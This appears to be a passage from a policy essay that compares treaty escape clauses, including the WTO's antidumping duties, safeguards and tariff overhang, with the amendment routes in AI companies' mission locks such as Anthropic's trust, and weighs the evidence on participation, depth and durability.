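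An easy exit weakens this signal, because a government that doesn't intend to comply can join to look respectable and leave when the promise becomes burdensome. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments intend to keep a promise and 40 don't, and that each of the 40 would gain 3 from looking respectable. If leaving carries no penalty, all 100 join, and an observer who learns that one of them has joined still sees a 60 percent chance that it is sincere. If leaving carries a penalty of 4, the 40 stay out and joining becomes proof of sincerity. The penalty barely deters the other 60, because if each has a one in ten chance of needing the exit, it expects to lose only 0.4.

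Signing a treaty without ratifying it may bind a state even less. Swaine (2003), in *Unsigning*, points out that such a state can drop its interim obligations without the delay that withdrawal clauses impose on full members.

A defender of flexibility could also use these numbers to reply that a penalty for exit discourages the insincere much more than the sincere, so drafters can keep the exit if they make the penalty large enough. Rosendorff and Milner argue similarly that when a government that has already joined accepts a penalty to use an escape clause, it shows that it intends to comply later.

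Leaving a treaty can also hurt a state even when the treaty imposes no penalty. Averell Schmidt finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. How much a state loses also depends on the treaty's subject. Helfer observes that a country leaving a trade agreement loses access to its partners' low tariffs, but a country leaving an environmental treaty can still enjoy the cleaner environment that the remaining members maintain. Insincere parties should therefore be a bigger problem in environmental treaties.

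The best evidence would come from governments that join only because they can leave. If they are insincere, they will behave like similar governments that stay out, and they will withdraw or invoke an escape clause the first time the promise requires a real sacrifice. If they are sincere but cautious, and the exit reassured them, their conduct will change after they join. Comparing all members with all outsiders won't settle the question, because many members would have joined and complied without an exit.

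### Reducing the effort to prepare

Parties often have to spend money in advance to be able to keep a promise when times are hard. Helfer quotes Swaine's prediction that parties who are free to leave a relationship whenever they like "will under-invest in reliance". Helfer writes mostly about states that fear their partners will leave, and companies can have the same fear. Bond notes in *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* that firms are more willing to commit resources to a foreign market when its government has committed to lower tariffs.

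Being able to escape can also lead a party to prepare less. Imagine a government that could spend 8 on retraining workers in a vulnerable industry. There is a 50 percent chance of a recession, in which keeping its tariff low would cost it 20 without the retraining and nothing with it. If the government can neither escape nor cheat, it expects to lose 10 by not preparing, so it spends the 8. If it can escape for a price of 3, it expects to lose only 1.5 by not preparing, so it doesn't spend the 8. When the recession comes, it can truthfully show that its workers would suffer without a higher tariff. It would therefore satisfy a rule that requires proof of need, even though its own failure to prepare created the need. The government would prepare only if escape cost more than 16.

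Supporters of flexibility can answer that a government won't prepare at all for a rigid treaty it refuses to sign. They can add that a government that must return to low tariffs after the recession still has a reason to help its industry adapt. For permanent exits, Helfer suggests that notice periods and a ban on leaving in the early years keep parties in the treaty long enough to stabilise it.

This disagreement is easier to test than the others because the effect should appear before anyone uses an exit. If exits discourage preparation, governments with easier exits will spend less on retraining or inspection, and exporters will build fewer factories to serve those governments' markets, even under treaties that nobody has left. If exits don't discourage preparation, spending will rise when governments join, regardless of how easily they can leave.

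### Escaping because everyone expects it

A known exit can itself create political pressure, which Rosendorff and Milner assume comes from outside the agreement. An industry has more reason to lobby for protection if the government can lawfully provide it. Governments also threaten to leave agreements as a bargaining tactic. Helfer recounts that in the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labor Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

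Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, describes how the expectation that a government will use an escape clause can lead it to do so. In his model, a government fixes the value of its currency but can devalue in a crisis if it accepts some political damage. Employers and workers agree on wages one period ahead. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they agree on higher wages to make up for it. If the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed, labour is too expensive and unemployment rises. Devaluing would now do more good than if nobody had expected it, so the government is more likely to devalue.

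Obstfeld's condition for a devaluation comes down to

E + K + U > P

where E is the devaluation that people expect on average, and K is the standing gap between the employment the government wants and the level the economy tends towards. U is the size of the latest shock to employment, and P rises with the political cost of devaluing. When E rises by one point, it takes a shock one point smaller to make the government devalue.

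In one of his numerical examples, the government devalues when the expected devaluation (E) and the shock (U) add up to more than about 1.92. Shocks range from −3 to 3, and small ones are more likely than large ones. If people expect an average devaluation of 0.48 percent per period, the government devalues only when the shock is above 1.44, which happens 13.5 percent of the time. If they expect 1.75 percent, a shock of 0.17 is enough, and the government devalues 44.6 percent of the time. Each expectation is correct on average. The government, its political cost and the economy are the same in both cases.

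| Outcome in Obstfeld's example | Chance of devaluation per period | Loss to society (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause, people expect few devaluations | 13.5% | 1.90 |
| Exchange rate fixed for good | 0% | 2.16 |
| Escape clause, people expect many devaluations | 44.6% | 2.65 |

The escape clause can therefore be better or worse than no clause, and the drafters can't be sure which, even after setting the political penalty for devaluation at the level that would produce the best outcome if people expected that outcome. Obstfeld calls the right penalty "necessary, but not sufficient". If the bad outcome is likely enough, he suggests making the penalty so high that it rules out devaluation, which amounts to removing the clause.

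With the example's numbers, doubling the political penalty for devaluing would stop a trusted government from ever doing it. But if people expected a devaluation in every period, wages would rise so much that the government would devalue anyway. The penalty would have to be roughly twelve times as high to rule that out.

The danger does not always arise. In another of Obstfeld's examples, the government has less to gain from surprising wage setters and is less inclined to give in to their expectations. Only one outcome is then possible, and it is better than the outcome under a permanently fixed rate.

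Supporters of flexibility could respond by replacing the government's discretion with a condition that someone else verifies. In Obstfeld's model, a devaluation would not change expectations if a binding rule specified the shocks that justify it. But the rule needs an enforcer, and the condition must be something that expectations can't affect. Unemployment would be a bad choice, because the mere expectation of a devaluation increases it.

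Obstfeld later connected this circular process to the collapse of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 and 1993. Rosendorff and Milner blame the same crisis on too little flexibility. If they are right, pressure on each currency should have followed the country's economic troubles. If expectations were the cause, countries with similar economies should have fared differently when markets expected different things of them, and pressure should ease as soon as a government permanently closes the exit, even before the economy improves.

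### What a higher price would cure

Relabelling and insincere joining depend on a light penalty for escape. When the penalty is heavy, the clause changes governments' conduct as well as their record, and parties that never meant to comply have little reason to join. A heavy penalty also gives a party a reason to prepare for hard times, but it protects the party's partners less reliably. They may still hold back on their own investments unless the penalty is paid to them as compensation, and Helfer notes that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten monetary penalties. Self-fulfilling escape can persist under a heavy penalty, and is certain to end only when the penalty is prohibitive.

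Even where a higher penalty for escape would work, the people who set it may not want one. Downs and colleagues believe that political leaders choose penalties "high enough to prevent constant defection but low enough to allow self-interested defection". Rosendorff and Milner recommend a similar, moderate penalty, but they ask what is best for governments, and they count the profits of protected firms among a government's benefits. Downs and colleagues see leaders granting favours to lobbies at the expense of the public. A penalty that is ideal for the governments that negotiate it can therefore be too low for the people they represent.

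## The case that treaty findings do not carry over to companies

Both sides of the dispute over escape clauses usually assume that the party to whom a government made a promise can respond when the government departs from it, as an exporting country can under a trade agreement. But a mission lock protects the public, which has no vote in the company or seat on its board and receives no payment when the company relaxes a safeguard. A critic can therefore accept all of Rosendorff and Milner's results on tariffs and still deny that they apply to corporate charters.

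One assumption behind the treaty findings does carry over to companies. Founders know as little as governments do about the pressure they will face in five years, when a rival may have taken their customers or investors may have lost patience. The other assumptions fit companies less well.

### Who could play the partner's part

Rosendorff and Milner compare governments negotiating an escape clause to people behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. A company writing its own mission lock knows that it will be the one to use the escape clause and that the public will bear the harm. It therefore has a reason to set a low penalty for using the clause, and the public isn't there to ask for a higher one.

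Someone else would have to act for the public. Investors have the most power, since an AI company needs their money to train large models. But they often gain when the company drops an expensive promise, so they are no more impartial about enforcing the lock than steelmakers are about a steel tariff. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which the trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues explain that the company and some groups of large, long-standing shareholders may enforce it, but they mention no such right for the public.

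Employees can do real damage by leaving, and they may know about a relaxed safeguard before any outsider does. But many also own shares, and each has to decide whether to protest without knowing who will join in. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes the same problem among citizens whose leader oversteps the constitution. The citizens do best if they all resist, but anyone who resists alone fares worst, so each tends to keep quiet. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same definition of a violation. A safety policy could do this for employees if it named a specific test and a specific result that must delay a release, rather than just promising "appropriate" safeguards.

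Customers can switch to a competitor, but they choose mainly on price and quality. A dangerous model may also harm people who have never bought anything from the company.

Rivals are more like trading partners, because they lose sales when a company drops a costly safeguard and releases its products sooner, and they can respond by dropping their own. That threat might deter the first company, but if it doesn't, the public is harmed by both the original lapse and the response. Two governments in a tariff war both want to end it because both are losing, whereas companies without safeguards may be content to stay that way, since most of the harm falls on other people.

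A state attorney general is a better candidate, because the office exists to act for the public and can take a company to court. But an attorney general can enforce only duties that the law recognises. If a company weakens its mission lock through its own amendment procedure, the attorney general may have no grounds to sue.

The founders of a locked company create the mission guardian to fill this gap, and a guardian that can replace directors has real power. But the guardian doesn't suffer the harm itself, so it must act from duty, where a trading partner would act from self-interest. A government that wants to raise a tariff can't first remove its trading partner, but a company's shareholders may be able to weaken or remove the guardian, as a large enough supermajority could under Anthropic's 2023 arrangement.

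### What participation would mean

A way out is supposed to attract more participants to a treaty. If it does the same for a mission lock, the added participants could be founders who adopt the lock, investors who fund a locked company, or rivals who adopt a similar lock.

The claim is most plausible for founders. A founder who fears being stuck with an untested design might accept a lock only if it can be amended. Allowing amendments would then have been useful, provided that the lock restrains the company before anyone amends it.

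Anthropic's founders also had to consider investors. According to Morley and colleagues, they believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Morley and colleagues describe the shareholders' power to amend the trust without the trustees as a safeguard for shareholders' interests. An exit clause reassures a hesitant government in much the same way. Defenders of the treaty comparison can fairly add that a mission lock protects nobody if the company can't raise enough money to matter.

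But an investor's participation differs from a government's. A country that joins a fishing treaty has to catch fewer fish. An investor who buys shares in a locked company accepts the guardian's power over the board but doesn't have to restrain anything else it owns, including shares in the company's rivals. The purchase shows only that the investor expects to make money despite the lock, perhaps because the mission and profit are compatible, or because it expects shareholders to remove the lock once it becomes expensive.

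Share prices might help to tell these apart. If investors pay less for shares in a company whose lock is hard to remove than in a similar company whose lock is easy to remove, they presumably expect the stricter lock to bind. If they pay the same, they either see no conflict between the mission and profit or don't believe in either lock.

The comparison with treaties is weakest for rivals. A charter binds only one company, so competitors can win customers from it without making any commitment themselves. Making the charter easy to amend gives them no reason to adopt a lock of their own, and may even discourage them, because a rival considering whether to match an expensive safeguard will want to know that the first company intends to keep it.

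### Suspension, amendment and irreversible harm

A company that postpones a safety test for a month and then resumes testing acts much like a government that uses an escape clause. Shareholders who take away the trustees' power to elect directors are doing something quite different, because the old rule does not return in the next period and the trustees no longer have the power to restore it. The argument for escape clauses therefore gives little support to letting shareholders make permanent amendments.

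Even a temporary suspension can do permanent harm. If a company publishes the files that make up a dangerous model and withdraws them a week later, everyone who downloaded them still has them.

An invented example shows why a penalty may not deter a company. A company gains 20 each time it relaxes a safeguard, and each time there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public 100,000. The expected harm is 100, or five times the gain. But if the company is worth 5,000, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 5. It will relax the safeguard however much compensation a court might later order. If it does this fifty times, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 5 percent. Most likely there will be no disaster, and the company's clean record will look like proof that relaxing the safeguard was safe.

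Charging the company before each use would be better. A charge of 95, on top of the 5 it already expects to lose, would make it weigh its gain against the full expected harm. But someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be only 10, and relaxing the safeguard would be worthwhile. Trade negotiators who set a penalty too low can learn from a few years of excessive tariffs and raise it, but whoever sets the charge for a rare disaster may get no clear sign of a mistake until the disaster happens.

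The trade model also assumes that cooperation will be as valuable after an escape as it was before. If one escape can destroy what the agreement was meant to protect, preserving the agreement does little good.

This objection does not apply to every safeguard. A company that publishes a report late or cuts its safety research for a year can later make up much of the loss. Escape clauses are easier to defend for promises such as publishing reports or funding safety research than for a promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

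### Replies from other treaties and from the law

Trade agreements are unusual because a breach injures another member, which can retaliate. A government that signs a human rights treaty promises to treat the people under its own authority decently, and the other members lose little if it doesn't. The people it injures are not parties to the treaty, just as the public is not a party to a mission lock. Governments still write derogation clauses into these treaties, so they must see some use for flexibility even when no injured member can retaliate.

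This reply is sound, but it makes the record of trade agreements less relevant to companies and the record of human rights treaties more relevant. It also doesn't remove the need for an enforcer. Citizens can often vote, protest or sue at home, which may explain the difference Neumayer found between democracies and autocracies. People outside a company have fewer ways to restrain it.

Treaties on prisoners of war also protect people who never signed them. Rosendorff and Milner cite James Morrow's argument that these treaties often survive frequent battlefield violations, but that each side has to punish its own offenders publicly. Each side has a strong reason to do so because the enemy holds prisoners too. A company would face no comparable threat if it failed to punish its own breaches.

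Founders could create such a threat by contract. A company might promise to pay a large customer a fixed sum if the company drops a safeguard, or deposit money that it would forfeit to a charity in that event. Delaware's law on purpose trusts let Anthropic's lawyers specify who may enforce the trust, and other drafters could presumably choose someone who owns no shares.

Contracts even give companies an advantage over governments here, because a court can order a company to pay a penalty. But the two sides of a contract can usually agree to end it, and a customer who wants the new model quickly might waive the penalty just when the public needs it enforced. Legislators can solve this by making a regulator responsible for enforcement. But the company would then be obeying the law, and its own promise would matter only where it went further.

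### National constitutions as a closer comparison

When it comes to permanent changes, a mission lock is more like a national constitution than a trade agreement. A constitution sets rules for a single organisation, restrains its leaders for the benefit of a wider public, and usually includes a procedure for amending it. If a constitution is too hard to amend, people who want change may discard it altogether.

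Elkins and colleagues tested this idea on the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. They identified 792, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was only 17 years. They classed a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if they didn't. They counted a constitution as ended when a government replaced or formally suspended it.

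Elkins and colleagues measured how easy a constitution was to amend by first estimating how features of the amendment procedure, such as the number of bodies involved and the legislative majority required, affected the chance of an amendment in any given year. They then calculated that chance for each constitution as if its country were average in every other way. They couldn't just count amendments, because political upheaval might cause a constitution both to be amended often and to end early.

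A constitution that was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could review whether laws complied with them.

Ginsburg and Melton later attributed the 200-year life of Norway's constitution to its flexibility, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Norwegian politicians must propose an amendment soon after one general election and can't vote on it until after the next, so an amendment process can be slow and still be flexible.

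But a constitution can outlast the limits it places on leaders. Getúlio Vargas, the president of Brazil, could not stand for re-election in 1938 under the 1934 constitution, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. More recently, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again. Elkins and colleagues count the 1934 constitution as ended and the amended ones as surviving, although all four presidents escaped a limit on their time in office. By the same standard, a company's charter would count as surviving if shareholders lawfully stripped the mission guardian of its powers, even though the mission lock would be gone.

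Easy amendment therefore lengthens a constitution's life partly by definition. Elkins and colleagues show that most amendments are modest. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, they found a correlation of 0.98 between the versions before and after a year of amendments, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. But a term limit may be only one of those features, so removing it would barely change the correlation.

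Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, criticises the measure of amendment ease because it combines the rules with how often countries actually amended their constitutions and with social conditions such as economic development. Elkins and colleagues partly answer this by holding the other conditions at their average. But actual amendments still determine how much weight each rule receives. If countries that are inclined to amend their constitutions also tend to choose a particular procedure, the measure will attribute the effect of that inclination to the procedure.

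Two of the three researchers later doubted that the rules matter much. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, argue that a country's "amendment culture", its general willingness to change its constitution, predicts change better than the formal procedure. They measure this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that past amendments are too similar to the outcome Ginsburg and Melton want to explain, so including them in a statistical test can hide the effect of the rules.

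Tsebelis's own index is based mainly on the rules, adding up the majorities that elected bodies or voters must reach. Greece, for example, scores 1.1 because one parliament must approve an amendment by three fifths and another by a simple majority, with an election in between. Across 94 democracies, stricter rules went with fewer amendments. Countries with easy rules varied widely in how often they amended their constitutions, since being able to amend a constitution doesn't mean anyone wants to. This is good evidence that thresholds affect how often amendments happen, but it does not test whether flexible constitutions last longer.

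The same rule can also work differently than its drafters intended. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, explain that the election between the two Greek votes was meant to give the people a say. In practice, Greeks vote for the party they prefer overall, and the proposed amendment rarely matters. Shareholders could likewise vote on a mission lock for unrelated reasons if the board tied the vote to a merger or a funding round they wanted.

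Constitutions also tend to last longer when the public takes part in making and changing them. In *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), Friedman applies the framework of Elkins and colleagues to New Hampshire, whose constitution dates from 1784, but calls the exercise anecdotal. Town meetings there rejected earlier drafts before they accepted the constitution. The state later made amendments easier without giving politicians the final word. Amendments originally had to wait for a convention, which might be years away. Since a reform proposed in 1964, 60 percent of the legislature can put an amendment to the voters, two thirds of whom must approve it. Those voters are the people the constitution protects, whereas the vote in a company usually belongs to shareholders, who may profit from removing the protection.

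Anthropic's lawyers tried to limit this danger by making the shareholders' route harder to use over time. Morley and colleagues say the required supermajority grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, became easier to change after thirty years. A rising threshold makes sense if the main danger is that shareholders will grow more tempted to remove the lock, but it is riskier if the design has flaws that only show up later.

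### When the treaty argument would apply

The argument that a controlled way out makes a promise more durable could reasonably extend to a company if its route for change met the following conditions:

- The founders or investors would have refused the lock without the route, and the lock makes the company do something it would not otherwise do.
- Someone independent of the company learns of every use and can penalise abuse, and the company can't use the same route to remove that enforcer.
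- Each use costs the company enough to discourage casual use. If the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay afterwards, it pays in advance.
- A suspension ends on a date or event that the company doesn't control, and the original safeguard then applies again.
- The route excludes actions that could cause severe and irreversible harm.
- A permanent change requires public notice, a delay, and the consent of someone who represents the public and gains nothing from the change.

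## Whether flexible trade agreements attract more members and deeper promises

Trade is the best area for testing the theory of escape clauses, because governments publish their tariffs product by product and must hold a formal investigation before using most exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts that governments will join an agreement more readily, and promise more in it, if they can escape their commitments later. Kucik and Reinhardt tested this prediction on GATT and the WTO in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), observing that scholars had produced little evidence for it.

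### Antidumping laws and WTO membership

Kucik and Reinhardt studied antidumping duties, which they regard as the trade system's main flexibility provision. A country may charge such a duty on top of its promised tariff if a foreign firm injures a domestic industry by selling a product in that country for less than it charges in its own market, or for less than the product costs to make. But a government can use this right only if it has a domestic antidumping mechanism, meaning a law and officials to investigate dumping. Only some countries have one, so Kucik and Reinhardt used its presence to measure whether a country could escape its tariff promises.

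They found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to set up a mechanism. This fits the theory, since a government that has promised nothing can raise its tariffs whenever it likes and has little need for an exception. They also found that countries with a mechanism were more likely to join, accepted lower caps on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The lower tariffs are the best evidence of deeper promises, because they change what importers pay. A government that charges 10 percent can lower its cap from 60 percent to 40 without changing what it charges.

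Countries choose whether to have an antidumping law, so a link between these laws and lower tariff caps may not be causal. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries have already decided to open their markets and will accept tariff caps of 10 percent, while the other 50 want caps of 40 percent. Antidumping laws don't affect what either group will accept. But 40 of the liberalising countries adopt one, because they expect complaints from industry, and only 10 of the others do. The average cap is then 16 percent among countries with a law and 34 percent among those without. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that the law lowered caps by 18 points.

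Kucik and Reinhardt therefore accounted for these choices in their statistical model, and antidumping mechanisms were still associated with wider membership and lower tariffs. This makes their study much stronger than a simple comparison, though the correction relies on assumptions about why countries adopt the laws. If a reforming government passes an antidumping law and cuts tariffs for the same reason, a researcher can isolate the law's effect on tariffs only by finding something that influenced the law but affected tariffs in no other way.

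Selection can also hide a real benefit of flexibility, because governments that are less sure of their support at home may be the ones that insist on exceptions. In the draft paper *When Win-Sets Turn Volatile*, Biffi and Winkler find that governments facing more uncertainty at home sign fewer preferential trade agreements, in which a few countries give one another better terms than they give everyone else. The agreements they do sign contain more provisions for adjusting the terms later. Comparing signed agreements would then mean comparing flexible treaties between uncertain governments with rigid treaties between confident ones, and would leave out the treaties that nobody signed.

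An ideal test would compare trade agreements with and without escape provisions. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* points out that this comparison isn't available, because existing trade agreements rule out some forms of flexibility but never all of them.

### Having an exception and using it

Economists who studied how often governments use antidumping duties, rather than just whether they can, reached less favourable results. The WTO report describes a study by Michael Moore and Maurizio Zanardi of 23 developing countries between 1988 and 2004. Countries that had used antidumping duties more did not go on to make larger tariff cuts, and may have made smaller ones. They warn that they didn't account for the value of trade in each case and that their results are sensitive to the statistical assumptions.

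Their findings are compatible with Kucik and Reinhardt's. Having an exception available can encourage governments to promise more, even if the governments that use it most are the least committed to free trade. Rosendorff and Milner's argument about joining and promising is mainly about availability, so Kucik and Reinhardt's measure is the closer test of it.

Case studies also support the theory. Finger and Nogués, also cited in the report, examined seven Latin American countries that opened their markets, most of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They concluded that governments could not have won political support for opening without promising industry access to antidumping duties and safeguards, the WTO's name for measures under its escape clause. The study is useful evidence about the bargains reformers struck, but it can't establish that every one of those governments would have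 failed without the exceptions, because it has no comparison group of similar countries that tried to open their markets without them.

Feinberg and Reynolds, also cited by the WTO, studied 24 countries after the Uruguay Round and estimated that there would have been 23 percent fewer antidumping cases between 1996 and 2003 if governments had not agreed to the tariff cuts. This could mean that governments were taking back what they had conceded. It could also mean that they had conceded more because they knew they could escape, and that some of them later needed to.

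The choice between these readings depends on how much of the tariff cut governments took back. Kuenzel (2026), in *The Trade Effects of Temporary Trade Barriers Over Their Life Cycle*, reports an average final antidumping duty of 49.4 percent between 1995 and 2023, compared with an average ordinary tariff of 7 percent. Temporary duties, most of which are antidumping duties, reduce imports from the targeted exporters by about 24 percent while the final duties are in force. A duty can therefore easily outweigh an earlier tariff cut on the affected products.

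But governments impose these duties on few products. Jakubik and Piermartini (2019), in *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty*, calculate that antidumping actions between 1997 and 2011 covered at most 0.96 percent of world trade. Kuenzel finds that temporary duties can cover more than 5 percent of imports in the countries that use them most.

Suppose a country cuts all its tariffs from 17 percent to 7 percent, then adds a 49 percent antidumping duty on products that made up 1 percent of its imports. Its average tariff rises by about half a percentage point, so it keeps about 9.5 points of its 10-point cut. If the duties apply to 5 percent of its imports, it keeps about 7.5 points. On these figures, antidumping duties weaken the promise but leave most of it in place.

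The average slightly understates how much the exception weakens the promise, because the duties are concentrated in particular industries. According to the WTO, metals and chemicals accounted for nearly half of all antidumping cases between 1979 and 2007, though each made up less than a tenth of world imports in the 2000s. If keeping the promise required the most change in those industries, the loss of depth is larger than the average suggests.

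Governments can also permanently raise a tariff cap if they compensate their partners. Requests to do so rise after each round of trade talks and peak about five years later. In the report's interpretation, governments discover only gradually that they have promised too much. This supports one premise of the case for flexibility, that governments sign without knowing how burdensome a promise will be.

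### Depth in preferential agreements

Preferential trade agreements vary more in depth than WTO membership does, so comparing them should show whether deeper promises need more flexibility. Robert Teh and colleagues, whose study the WTO report cites, examined 74 of these agreements and found that only nine had abolished antidumping duties between members and only five had abolished safeguards. The great majority combined freer trade with a formal way out, much as the theory predicts.

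The exceptions to this pattern don't fit the theory well, however, because they were among the deepest agreements. Their members traded more with one another and had aligned more of their domestic policies, such as those on product standards and competition. The relationship between depth and flexibility may therefore reverse at some point, so that countries keep an escape clause when they only lower tariffs but give it up when they merge their markets.

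The report responds that deeper integration needs other kinds of flexibility, citing the European Union's structural funds, which transfer money to newer members. These payments make a promise easier to keep, but they don't let a member change it or do less than it promised. If such payments count as flexibility, it is hard to think of a lasting agreement that would be evidence against the theory. A more natural reading is that compensating those who lose from a promise can sometimes substitute for an escape clause.

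### Unused tariff room

Many governments charge much lower tariffs than their WTO caps allow. Trade economists call the difference binding overhang, or water. A country with a cap of 40 percent and a tariff of 10 percent can raise the tariff by 30 percentage points at once, without holding an investigation or compensating its partners. According to the WTO, governments in many developing countries could raise between 70 and 90 percent of their tariffs by 15 points without exceeding their caps.

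This is the most permissive flexibility in the trade system. Some governments still use a formal exception, going through an antidumping investigation even when they have enough of this flexibility to avoid one. *Law, politics, and the true cost of protectionism* (Pelc and Busch, 2013) examines why.

One reason for a government to go through an investigation, though it is harder than simply raising a tariff, is to show trading partners that it has a specific problem and intends to return to its promise. An investigation can show this because it follows strict rules and other governments can challenge it, whereas raising a tariff without one cannot. An antidumping duty can also target the exporters causing the problem, while an ordinary tariff generally applies to all exporters.

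Pelc and Busch tested their explanation on 22 emerging economies that had both options. Governments used formal exceptions when imports had risen enough for them to prove injury, but not so much that they had no incentive to do so. Otherwise they used their tariff room. Jakubik and Piermartini suggest the incentive might fade because partners will accept a tariff increase without a formal finding if the surge in imports is large enough. In their data, though, both antidumping actions and ordinary tariff increases become more frequent as surges grow.

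In *WTO Tariff Commitments and Temporary Protection* (2019), Kuenzel studied 30 WTO members from 1996 to 2014 and found that governments use formal exceptions more when they have less room to raise tariffs within their WTO commitments. A new investigation was nearly five times as likely the following year for products with no such room as for products with more than 40 percentage points of it. The link remained after Kuenzel accounted for retaliation, economic conditions, domestic politics and competition from imports.

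Earlier studies found mixed evidence of a link between tariff cuts and antidumping cases. Kuenzel argues that they should have measured the gap between a government's tariff cap and the tariff it charges. A government that lowers its cap from 80 percent to 60 percent while charging 10 percent can still raise its tariff by 50 points, so the cut gives it no reason to turn to antidumping duties.

Tariff room and formal exceptions are therefore mostly substitutes, though exceptions replace only a small share of the tariff increases that a tight cap prevents. Jakubik and Piermartini examined how 129 WTO members responded to surges in imports between 1996 and 2011. Where governments had room, they raised the tariff in 4.3 percent of cases and began an antidumping action in 0.11 percent. Where they had none, they began an antidumping action in 0.27 percent. A tight cap thus went with about one additional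 antidumping action for every 27 tariff increases that governments could not make. This comparison is rough because products with and without room differ in other ways, but it suggests that governments that could not raise a tariff usually did not turn to antidumping instead.

Governments may have replaced some tariff protection with other barriers. Kuenzel's *Non-tariff Measures vs. Tariffs* (2024), which studied 97 countries from 1996 to 2020, found that less room to raise tariffs also predicted more non-tariff measures, such as import licences and technical standards. These measures can restrict trade too, so a low tariff under a tight cap overstates the depth of a country's commitment if its government makes up part of the difference with regulation.

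In *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011), Pelc suggests that governments must give something up both to obtain flexibility in negotiations and to use it. A government that can already devalue its currency or impose antidumping duties will therefore ask for less room to raise tariffs. It will even withhold that room from industries that can rely on antidumping duties, although those industries tend to have the most political influence.

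This makes Kuenzel's findings harder to interpret. A tight cap may push an industry towards antidumping duties, but negotiators may also have accepted the tight cap because they knew the industry could use those duties. In the second case, the exception made a stricter promise possible, as Kucik and Reinhardt found across countries and as Beshkar and Bond's model predicts when proof is easy to obtain.

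Tariff caps can restrain governments even when they leave room for increases. Jakubik and Piermartini estimate that governments would be 4.5 times as likely to raise a tariff after a surge in imports if the WTO set no caps. The share of world trade affected by such responses would rise from about 1 percent to 10.5 percent. They extrapolate from behaviour under the caps to a world without them, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. But the direction is plausible, because even a loose cap rules out the largest increases.

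### Governments use the easiest exception

Some formal exceptions are much harder to use than others, and governments have favored the easier ones. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counts 18 measures under Article XIX, the GATT escape clause, between 1987 and 1994. Governments imposed more than 700 antidumping duties in the same years.

The Uruguay Round then relaxed the rule on compensation. By Bown's count, governments imposed 20 safeguard measures in the first five years under the new rules, or about four a year, up from about two a year before. Governments imposed 333 antidumping duties between 1995 and 1997 alone, and Sandkamp and Yalcin (2020) report that almost 1,900 were in force in 2019.

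The pattern is clear, though the counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. A safeguard usually applies to nearly all exporters of a product and counts once, while antidumping duties on the same product from five countries count five times.

| | Safeguard | Antidumping duty | Tariff increase below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government must prove | Serious injury, caused mainly by increased imports | Dumping, and material injury | Nothing |
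| Compensation | Usually none for three years, then due | None | None |
| Exporters affected | Nearly all | Those the government names | Generally all |
| Duration | Four years, or eight with an extension | Review after five years, with no limit on extensions | No limit |
| Frequency | About 7 new measures a year | About 113 new measures a year | 3,452 increases by 50 countries between 2005 and 2006 |

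Bown explains why dropping compensation made so little difference. If a partner challenges a doubtful antidumping duty and wins, WTO rules limit its retaliation to the harm it suffered. Sometimes the two governments settle, as when Australia ended a dispute with Switzerland over coated paper by cancelling and refunding its provisional duties. A government that misuses antidumping law therefore risks little more than it would owe for a legitimate safeguard. It can also blame the foreign firm for unfair pricing instead of admitting that its own industry has become uncompetitive.

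Poorer countries often find an ordinary tariff increase the easiest exception to use, because an antidumping investigation requires lawyers and economists. The six countries with the most large tariff increases in the WTO's sample were all African. But many of these increases had nothing to do with emergencies. A country that joins a customs union, for instance, may have to adopt the union's higher tariff.

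Rosendorff and Milner's model has one escape clause, so the drafters can set the penalty for using it. When an agreement has several, a government will generally use the least burdensome one, so a carefully designed clause matters only if it is easier to use than the others. Likewise, a company that can either meet the conditions of a strict exception in its safety policy or rewrite the policy will probably do whichever is easier.

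### Durability and compliance

There is much less evidence on whether exceptions help trade agreements survive than on whether they attract members and deepen promises. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested an early version of the theory, in which governments are most tempted to abandon an agreement when imports surge, so a well-designed agreement would let them raise tariffs temporarily at those times. In American data from 1997 to 2006, antidumping duties and safeguards did become more likely after imports had grown.

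This shows that the United States used the exceptions roughly when the theory predicts, but not that it would otherwise have abandoned its promises. An industry that wants protection for ordinary commercial reasons will also ask for it when imports rise. Hillberry and McCalman, whom Kuenzel cites, later found that American firms tended to file antidumping petitions just after demand for imports had fallen, which suggests that some petitions are a response to a weak economy at home more than to foreign competition.

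Finger and Nogués offer more direct evidence, though only from a few countries. Latin American governments had reversed their trade reforms in earlier economic crises, but they kept the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Finger and Nogués partly credit the exceptions for this, particularly in Argentina. But these governments had also signed new trade agreements, privatised state companies and made many other economic changes, any of which could have made the reforms harder to undo.

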